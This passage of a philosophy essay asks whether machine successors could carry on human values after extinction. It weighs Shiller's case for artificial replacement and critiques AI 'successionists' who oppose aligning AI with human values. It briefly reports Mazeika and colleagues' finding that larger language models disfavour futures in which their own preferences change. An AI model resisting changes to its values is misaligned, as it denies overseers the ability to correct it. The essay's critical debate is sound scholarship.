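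Erler's doubt also covers machines that aren't any particular person, like those in Case C. He imagines a world full of systems like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. Some would do for science or morality what AlphaZero did for games, and they would keep making advances, with no conscious being to notice. He questions whether such a world would have much value. Someone could reply that a proof is beautiful even if nobody ever sees it. Perhaps so, but if that were enough, it's hard to see why anyone should build machines to find the proof, since the theorem was true all along.

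Erler thinks the case for successors would be much stronger if they were conscious, and he suggests reading Lavazza and Vilaça as giving a reason to develop conscious AI. If people could also survive as those machines, he would call the result a "benign" extinction, because humanity would disappear but its individual members would not.

### A value between instrumental and intrinsic

Lavazza and Vilaça accept that sentient beings are the main source of value, and that unconscious machine successors would preserve only part of what a world of conscious people contains. But they deny that these machines would be mere tools.

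Lavazza and Vilaça conclude that the machines' value would be more than instrumental and less than intrinsic, "of an intermediate and per se new kind". They give three reasons. First, the machines could behave morally even if they had no moral motives, as Klara may do when she gives up a component for Josie. Lavazza and Vilaça would call them moral agents of their own kind and grant them some moral status. Second, the machines would be "active witnesses" to the valuable things that people had done. Third, they might bring back conscious life, either by restarting biological life or by finding out how to make machines conscious.

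If the value really is new, some of it should remain when the machines can't bring about anything of intrinsic value. Suppose the successors learn that no animals have survived, that conscious life will never return, and that no visitors will ever come to Earth. Their laboratories are now useless. They are still witnesses to human history, but they have nobody to tell. They still behave morally towards one another, but none of them can suffer or be glad, so when one robot gives its last battery to another, nobody is better off. Most of what made the machines seem valuable is gone, which suggests that it was instrumental value.

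Lavazza and Vilaça's later descriptions fit this result. In their reply to Glannon, they say the machines have "instrumental value to an intrinsic value". In their reply to Erler, they say the machines could have a value "oriented towards" preserving the human heritage and creating new life that could become conscious. A fire engine's value is oriented towards saving lives in the same sense, and we don't need a new kind of value to explain why a town should own one.

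But Lavazza and Vilaça also say that the successors' value comes from their continuity with human beings. Many people would refuse to exchange a grandmother's wedding ring for an identical one. Some philosophers say that such a ring has final value, meaning that it is worth having for its own sake, because of its history. Its value doesn't come from its intrinsic nature, which the identical ring shares, and it isn't instrumental, because the ring isn't for anything. Machines that people had made and taught, and that remembered them, could be valuable in the same way.

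This is the best interpretation of the intermediate value, but it gives Lavazza and Vilaça less than they want. The archive in Case A has the same kind of history, so it would also have this value, even though it does nothing, moral or otherwise. A ring also probably stops mattering in this way once nobody is left to treasure it. If so, the successors would have this value only while human beings were alive to be glad of them.

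Lavazza and Vilaça mention knowledge and its advancement as another source of value besides sentience, and they think unconscious machines might pursue it better than people do. If knowledge is valuable in itself, even when no conscious being has it, the machines' world would contain intrinsic value, and we would again not need an intermediate kind. But Erler meant the AlphaZero world to make us doubt that such a world contains intrinsic value.

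The machines' value could be instrumental and still be large. If nothing else could ever bring conscious life back to the Earth, they might be the most valuable tools ever made. Their worth would depend on their chance of success. In the invented figures used earlier to compare successors with prevention, successors were the better use of the money only if their world was worth more than a fifth of ours. If the machines mattered only as a means to new conscious life, and that life would be worth as much as the human future, they would need a better than one-in-five chance of producing it. That would be hard to achieve, since nobody has yet made life from simple chemicals, let alone a conscious mind.

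It would also change what the builders should aim for. A machine good at chemistry and patient enough for a million-year project would be more useful than one with Anna's sense of humour. Human values would still matter, because the machines would need a reason to restart life and to treat the new creatures well. For that, the machines might only need to act on human values as reasons, even if they never cared about them.

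### Successors with living brain tissue

In their reply to Erler, Lavazza and Vilaça suggest hybrids of digital devices and brain organoids, meant to process information both in sequence and in parallel. They also hope the research would clarify how much energy computing requires and the limits to what AI can learn.

If our kind of consciousness needs a biological basis, as Sauchelli suspects, hybrids are more promising than any improvement in software. But a conscious hybrid would not necessarily care about human values. The organoid might have some dim feeling of warmth or discomfort while the digital part did all the reasoning about honesty and justice. The hybrid would then have experiences and act on human values without anyone in it caring about honesty. To transmit caring, the builders would have to connect the organoid and the digital part so that the hybrid minded when something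 it valued went badly.

That would also make it able to suffer, a risk that an unconscious machine doesn't carry. Lavazza and Vilaça acknowledge that using human brain organoids raises ethical problems. If the connection went wrong, the last human generation might leave behind thousands of beings in constant distress, with nobody to switch them off.

Living tissue would also bring back part of the problem the successors were meant to solve. Human brain cells need warmth, oxygen and a steady supply of nutrients, and the disaster in this scenario is a climate human bodies can't survive. Hybrids might last where people could not, because a sealed tank for an organoid is much easier to maintain than a shelter for a town. But engineers who could keep human brain tissue alive for centuries on such a planet should first find out whether they could keep a few people alive there too.

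## Whether the makers' values have a moral claim on the future

Even if engineers could build machines that held human values for thousands of years, that would not settle whether anyone ought to build them. A woman who promised her father she would look after his grave owes it to him to do so, but she has no duty to vote the way he did. People may similarly have some claims on whatever comes after them, but not others.

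Some moral claims would require the last human beings to pass their values on, and others would require their successors to keep those values. Anna's generation may have an excellent reason to teach its machines chamber music, but the machines may do nothing wrong if they stop playing it a century later.

### What living people need from the future

Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after we die. He thinks much of what we do depends on it. In his asteroid case, a scientist seeking a cure for cancer would have little reason to continue, because even a cure found tomorrow would help patients for only a short time. Scheffler expects projects to suffer most if they may take a very long time to succeed or if their value lies in helping many people over many years, and cancer research fits both descriptions. He is less sure about novels and theoretical physics, and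 thinks the pursuit of comfort and pleasure would suffer least.

Someone could object that this only shows that pursuing a goal nobody can reach is pointless. Scheffler agrees that it is pointless, but he is interested in how happily people work for goals they don't expect to see achieved. The thought of her own death doesn't discourage the scientist from doing her research, but the thought of everyone else dying would. He concludes that in some respects other people's survival matters more to us than our own.

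The asteroid also kills everybody's friends and children, which alone might explain the dismay. Scheffler therefore describes a second case, in which the human race becomes infertile and nobody dies early. He takes it from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. According to a handout on MIT OpenCourseWare, people in the novel lose interest even in food, sex and nature. James was guessing how people would react, and Scheffler offers his own account as a conjecture too.

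Danaher thinks machines could supply what these people lack. In the infertility case we grieve for the absence of strangers who aren't closely related to us, so he infers that genes are not what matters. He thinks it matters instead that future beings think and value roughly as we do and carry on similar projects. He then runs the asteroid case again with a next generation made up entirely of androids like Data from *Star Trek*. He finds the thought of their destruction about as upsetting, and concludes that we could care just as much about an artificial future.

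But Data is a likeable character with friends, and Danaher specifies that his emotion chip is installed. Readers might be much less upset about the racks and cables of Case C. In reply to doubts about consciousness, Danaher points out that we have to infer it from behaviour in our own children too. But we also know that our children have brains like ours.

How much machines could help also depends on the project. A mathematician could hope that they would finish her proof, but the cancer researcher could hope for very little, since machines do not get cancer. Danaher lists knowledge, art and the relief of suffering as the projects that count most, and says they have little to do with our biology. But he also counts it as an advantage that artificial offspring might feel no pain. If nobody could suffer, the relief of suffering would be complete, and the machines would have nothing to carry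 on.

Scheffler describes another need that machines might meet better. People want what he calls a personalised relation to the future. If your friends outlive you, the world after your death seems more like a party you had to leave early and less like a gathering of strangers. Nations and communities can provide this relation even for people who will never know most of their fellow members, and traditions let people see themselves as custodians of values that will later belong to others. Whether machines inherit our values matters a great deal to this need. Anna could imagine being at home among machines that kept up her quartets, but not on a planet of contented machines with no interest in anything she loved.

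This gives Anna's generation a good reason to pass its values on, but it gives the machines much less reason to keep them. Danaher points out that, for Scheffler, a pill that made people falsely believe in a long human future would not solve the problem, so the makers need their values to actually continue. But a grandmother may need her grandson to become a priest just as badly, and he can still choose another career without wronging her.

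The philosopher Mark Johnston, who reviewed Scheffler's book in the Boston Review, has argued that on this view life is a Ponzi scheme, as Danaher reports. Each generation would get its meaning from the next, and the last one would have nobody to pay it. To see how serious this is, suppose that a share *d* of each generation's meaning depends on how meaningful the next generation's lives are, and that the rest does not. If a generation with a full future behind it scores 1, then:

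- the last generation scores 1 − d;
- the generation before it scores (1 − d) + d(1 − d) = 1 − d²;
- the generation *k* places before the last scores 1 − dᵏ⁺¹.

If *d* is one half, the last generation keeps 50 per cent of its meaning, its parents' generation keeps 75 per cent, and people nine generations before the end keep 99.9 per cent. The loss falls mostly on the last few generations, who would have the most to gain from building successors. Every generation loses all its meaning only if *d* is 1, which would mean that life has no meaning apart from what it gets from the future. Very few people would accept that, since even a meal with friends seems to have some meaning of its own.

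### Keeping the valued things or keeping up valuing

Shiffrin cares more about the practice of valuing than about particular valued things, so she asks for less from the future than Scheffler does. According to *Shiffrin, Seana Valentine*, she thinks the asteroid is so dispiriting because valuable things would end "for no reason or for bad reasons". A town that gives up bullfighting after thirty years of argument has lost a tradition for a reason, unlike a town whose theatre is washed away by a flood.

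She also imagines discovering that aliens created us very recently and planted false evidence of a human past. She thinks this would be unsettling, but not nearly as bad as discovering that we had no future. If she is right, people need successors of some kind more than they need their history. The successors might then lose little by forgetting their makers, as long as they still valued things and had reasons for what they did.

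Shiffrin would welcome a rational species after us, provided it appreciated what we valued and why. A machine could do that without agreeing with us, just as a historian can understand what a Roman saw in gladiator fights without wanting to bring them back. So the makers would not have to fix their own values in the machines, but they would have to leave good records and beings capable of valuing. Unconscious machines might not be capable of that.

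### What people might owe to the dead

Many people in the past gave up comfort, money or their lives to benefit future generations. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), Patrick Kaczmarek and S. J. Beard argue that if humanity allowed itself to die out, it would wrong these people by making their sacrifices less worthwhile. The argument is attractive because it implies that extinction would wrong somebody even if every living person agreed to it.

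Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, objects that "realising the benefits of a sacrifice" is ambiguous. Suppose a village went hungry one winter to save its seed corn, and people lived on the harvests for the next three hundred years. It seems natural to say the benefits of that sacrifice have already been realised. Kaczmarek and Beard's conclusion needs a more demanding reading, on which stopping now would still deprive the villagers of something.

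Her second objection is that their main argument assumes, without support, that there are existential benefits and that these are important. An existential benefit is one that a person receives by coming into existence. If existence is not a benefit, people who are never born miss nothing, and a generation that has no children withholds nothing that the villagers wanted posterity to have.

Whether machines could honour such a debt depends on what the dead were trying to achieve. The villagers saved corn so that people could eat, and machines that outlived people could not fulfil that purpose. But someone who went to prison for copying out forbidden poems wanted the poems to survive, and machines that recited them would give her at least part of what she wanted. In the slow climate disaster, where nobody chooses extinction, keeping the poems may be all that anyone can do for her.

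The debt can't extend to everything the dead valued, though. Soldiers who died defending slavery gave up as much as soldiers who died fighting it, but nobody owes it to them to preserve slavery. We have to decide which causes deserved the sacrifice before we know what we owe, so a value has no claim on anyone merely because our ancestors held it.

### The value of humanity itself

In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), the philosopher Johann Frick argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response is to sustain it. This differs from wanting as many happy lives as possible. Similarly, someone who loves an old wood looks after it and would not cut it down to grow a larger one in its place.

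Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, examines why it often seems right to keep an existing thing of value even when something equally good or better could replace it. Of the three explanations he distinguishes, Nebel favours object-affecting conservatism, which is concerned with the thing that already exists. Roughly, replacing an old wood with a new one would be bad for the old wood, whereas nothing is harmed if the new one never grows.

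Frick's view gives a strong reason not to replace human beings while they can still live, but it is harder to apply once extinction is certain. If humanity means human beings, a machine can't preserve its value, just as a photograph can't preserve the value of a burning painting, though a curator may still want the photograph for other reasons. If humanity instead means a long history of reasoning, art and moral life whose participants happen to have been human so far, then suitable machines might continue it.

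Some smaller things that people value for their own sake could survive more easily. A language outlives its speakers if others have learned it, and a tradition of quartet playing can take on new kinds of players. Machines could keep these going whether or not the machines counted as part of humanity. But the reason to do so would be that they are worth keeping, and successors who found something more worthwhile to do could at least ask whether these things were still worth keeping.

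### Judging successors by their own lives

All these arguments give the past some say. In a 2017 paper, Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, gives it almost none. He asks only how well future beings would live, and his argument goes roughly like this:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. They will find it fairly easy to leave out human vices and frailties.
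3. Artificial creatures could therefore have much better lives than human beings, and make more efficient use of the Earth's resources.
4. We should make future generations much better off when it would cost us relatively little, even if our choice changes who will exist.
5. Humanity could die out gradually and in relative comfort, so the cost to us would be low.
6. We should therefore bring about our own extinction and devote the resources to artificial creatures.

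Shiller calls the fourth step the Future Beneficence Principle. He supports it by comparing it with a principle most people accept, that we should not make ourselves a little better off if doing so lowers the well-being of future generations by far more. His example is a climate policy that heats the planet. Such a policy also changes who meets whom and which children are born, so the people who suffer from it may owe their existence to it. If the policy is still wrong, it must be because it lowers overall well-being, since it doesn't make those particular people worse off than they would have been. Shiller then sees no good reason to forbid choices that lower the well-being of future generations without also favouring choices that raise it.

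He does not want anyone to use force or commit suicide, and he allows that people may have a right to have children. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do. The last humans need not be lonely, since they would have their artificial offspring for company.

Shiller considers three objections. The first is that our imperfections might make our lives richer. He replies that designers could give the new creatures whatever imperfections are good for them, even gambling problems. The second is that we could improve human beings instead. He thinks it would be easier to start from scratch, and improved humans would still need a lot of food and land. The third is that human beings might add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, and that we could keep a small number of people for the sake of diversity.

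None of the six steps involves inheritance. Suppose the last engineers can build either anxious machines that love human music or cheerful machines that have never heard of it. Shiller's principle favours the cheerful ones. Someone who wants a personalised future in Scheffler's sense would be tempted to build the anxious ones, and would have to explain why the machines should be miserable for her comfort. I don't think Shiller's opponents can easily answer this objection, because it would be selfish to give a child a painful life merely so that it would remember you.

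The makers' values come back into Shiller's argument through his hopes for the new creatures. He hopes they will be rational, deeply caring, loyal, wise and good-humoured, and that they will fall in love and write novels, all of which human beings admire. The makers have to decide what a good life is before they build creatures to live one, because nobody else is available to decide. Shiller could reply that loyalty and humour are good regardless of who admires them, but the makers would still be relying on their own judgement about that.

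The fifth step is also doubtful. If Scheffler is right about how much people depend on a future they can recognise, a plan for universal childlessness could greatly harm the last generations, unless they felt at home with the machines. Shiller accepts that some readers will treat his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions. Those who agree with Frick and Nebel could naturally reject the fourth step, because they think valuable things that exist deserve protection that merely possible ones do not.

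### The successionists

Some people in the AI industry hold a view like Shiller's with much more enthusiasm. In September 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "Worthy Successor". He uses the term for a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself" (quoted in Torres 2025, *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*).

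The journalist Sigal Samuel attended the event and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to a torch, and asked whether we should let AI carry the flame if AI could spread it much further. Samuel calls people with such views AI successionists. They think AI systems could become our moral superiors, and some conclude that it is wrong to hold these systems back or even to align them with human values.

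That conclusion does not follow. A superior being might have good reason to resent our control once it existed, but before anyone builds it there is nobody to resent anything, and its builders have to give it some dispositions. If they do not choose these with human values in mind, they will choose them in some other way or leave them to accident. A machine built carelessly would be no freer than one taught to be kind. The successionists also need a standard for calling a machine morally superior, and Faggella's standard, the spread of conscious experience, is one humans proposed.

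There is a better case against binding machines to their makers' values forever. If a machine came to understand morality better than its makers, rules that stopped it from acting on that understanding would do harm. This is a reason to let machines revise the values they inherit, but not a reason to give them none.

One researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. Unlike Faggella, he relies on transmission, but it is a very weak kind, since a machine could learn from every book ever written about kindness and still be cruel.

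Samuel replies to the successionists that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to us. This is close to Williams's defence of loyalty to human beings, and it answers anyone who thinks the universe would prefer us to step aside. But it does not show that machines have no claims, because if the successors are conscious, their lives will be valuable to them too.

It is hard to know how common the view is. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, reports that the author David A. Price has called the tech figures in this camp "cheerful apocalyptics". Samuel reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, but attendance is weak evidence of belief. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, also attended and told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool.

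### Partiality and the charge of extinctionism

Shiller expects people to resist his view out of attachment to their own species, which he compares to biases in favour of one's own sex or race. Scheffler's lectures suggest an answer. He considers the complaint that it is irrational to take comfort in being outlived by people who will soon die too, and replies that it is unclear what the criticism is based on if we make no mistake in reasoning and rely on no false belief. Racists usually do rely on false beliefs, but a couple can want human grandchildren without believing anything false about robots.

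Partiality towards one's descendants has limits. Parents may spend their savings on their own daughter, but they may not poison a better candidate for a job she wants. So partiality would permit people to keep having children and to refuse to let machines replace them, but not to build conscious machines and then treat them badly. Partiality can also extend to machines that people have raised and come to love. In the climate disaster, where human descendants are impossible, it might even support building heirs that resemble us over happier ones that do not.

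In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) sorts views about extinction by separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the process is bad, for instance because it causes suffering or cuts lives short. Extinction would therefore not be bad, on these views, if everyone freely decided to have no children. On further-loss views, the state of being extinct is also bad, because of what it rules out. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

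Torres mostly accepts an equivalence view, on which humanity's absence would not be bad, so successors would have nothing to make up for. They could still make the process of going extinct less bad. Torres suggests that people who knew the whole species was ending might suffer a special despair, and machines that cared for them and promised to continue their work might relieve some of it.

People who accept a further-loss view may have more reason to want successors, depending on which loss concerns them. The losses in the table are among those Torres lists.

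| What extinction would take away | Whether the machines of Case C could prevent the loss |
|---|---|
| The happy lives that future people would have had | Only if the machines are conscious and live well |
| Unfinished work, such as a complete science | Largely, if they take the work up |
| The only moral agents we know of | Yes, if they can act for moral reasons |
| Art and other things that are valuable in themselves | They could look after the objects, perhaps with nobody to enjoy them |
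| The memory of those who have died | They could keep the records, though perhaps without remembering anyone |

Inherited values hardly matter for the first loss, since machines could be happy with values quite unlike ours. They matter much more for unfinished work and for memory, because a successor that cared about neither would not finish the work or read the records.

Torres argues that replacement amounts to pro-extinctionism, even when its supporters define "humanity" broadly enough to say that they oppose human extinction. The label fits Shiller's plan, which calls for our extinction. But it also groups him with David Benatar, who thinks coming into existence is always a harm and would welcome an empty world. Shiller wants a world full of good lives, so an empty one would be a disaster by his standard.

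The label "digital eugenics" does not fit people who think extinction would be terrible and want to save something if it can't be avoided. Torres cites Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal for robotic heirs in a footnote and objects to the "digital eugenics" it explores. Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, protests that Torres elsewhere defines digital eugenicists as people who want to do away with biology altogether. He and Lavazza argued only that creating successors would be better than doing nothing if extinction were imminent and irreversible.

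Vilaça is right about this, and so serious a charge does not belong in a footnote. Torres might still reasonably worry about the proposal, though for a reason Torres's definition does not capture. An algorithm would choose which people to copy and which traits to keep, and Lavazza and Vilaça themselves ask whether criminals should have successors. Although they are not trying to get rid of human beings, they would be selecting supposedly better people for the future, and there are good historical reasons to be wary of that.

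Vilaça also complains that Torres describes whole movements from very few texts, using two works by Nick Bostrom to represent all transhumanists. That is a fair complaint about a survey. His challenge to Torres's claim that bioethicists have neglected the subject is less convincing. He cites two Google Scholar searches that returned 259 and 174 results, but a count of results can't show that any of the papers answered the question.

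### If the makers were partly wrong

If the merchants of Bristol had built machines in 1750 to carry on their values faithfully, the machines might still be defending the slave trade. Every generation has held some values that later ones found shocking, and ours is unlikely to be an exception. Shiller assumes that we could leave our vices out, but makers can leave out only the vices they recognise, and the merchants would not have counted slave trading as a vice.

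The makers could let the machines revise what they inherit, but then the machines might throw away something good. A simple model brings out what the choice depends on. Suppose that a share *r* of the makers' values are sound and the rest are mistaken. In each century, the machines correct any given mistake with probability *p*, and abandon any given sound value with probability *q*. If *x* is the share of sound values now, the expected share a century later is

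x(1 − q) + (1 − x)p

This stops changing when x = p / (p + q). In the long run, revision therefore does better than faithful preservation only if

p / (p + q) > r, or in other words p / q > r / (1 − r)

If half of the makers' values are sound, the machines will raise that share as long as they are more likely to correct a given mistake than to abandon a given sound value. If 90 per cent are sound, they have to be more than nine times as likely. For example, if the chance of correcting a mistake (*p*) is 10 per cent and the chance of abandoning a sound value (*q*) is 2 per cent, the share of sound values would eventually fall from 90 per cent to about 83. With *p* at 20 per cent and *q* at 1 per cent, it would rise to about 95.

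People who are confident in their values will therefore demand very reliable critics before they allow any revision. But the merchants of 1750 were also confident in their values. The makers can't observe *r*, and overestimating it is the kind of mistake that revision is meant to correct.

The chance of correcting a mistake also depends on who is there to complain. Enslaved people rebelled, escaped and wrote books about what had happened to them, which made the slave trade much harder to defend. Machines alone on a planet would hear from one another if they treated one another badly, but not from human beings who were no longer alive or from creatures they had decided not to bring back. To preserve criticism, the makers would have to build machines that were good at arguing, differed from one another and could safely disagree. They would also have to avoid building in the tendency Mazeika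 and colleagues found in larger language models to give low scores to futures in which their own preferences had reversed.

The makers would have to give the machines some values along with a capacity for criticism, because critics need something to argue from. Abolitionists appealed to beliefs that many of their opponents claimed to hold, such as that all human beings were children of the same God. A machine with excellent reasoning and no concern for anyone's suffering could examine the case against cruelty and find nothing persuasive in it. The starting values would have to include honesty about evidence and concern for whoever might get hurt, and the makers would have to protect these more firmly than the rest. Many countries similarly make a few articles of their constitutions especially hard to amend.

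Makers could also pass on the reasons for their conclusions. A rule against working on Sundays means little to a machine that has only the rule. If the machine also knows that people wanted a day on which no employer could call them in, it can consider whether any machine needs that protection, and then keep, change or drop the rule. Any of these outcomes would satisfy Shiffrin's wish that our successors appreciate what we valued and why.

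After enough revisions, the machines might hold none of their makers' original conclusions. Whether the inheritance would then be lost depends on what it was. Modern astronomers reject Kepler's theory that five regular solids fix the distances between the planets, but nobody thinks they have betrayed him, because he wanted to know how the planets moved. Moral inquiry may be similar, and makers who cared about getting it right should be glad if their successors corrected them. A love of chamber music is different because no discovery could show that it was a mistake. If the machines lost interest in the music, people who had wanted it to last would not get what they wanted.

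The makers would have little ground for complaint about their successors' tastes, since the successors have to live with those tastes. The dead have a better claim over their own affairs and over promises the machines made to them. If Anna's robot promised to play at her grave every spring, it would have a reason to keep playing even after it stopped enjoying the music. Later machines that had promised her nothing could decide for themselves whether to continue the custom.
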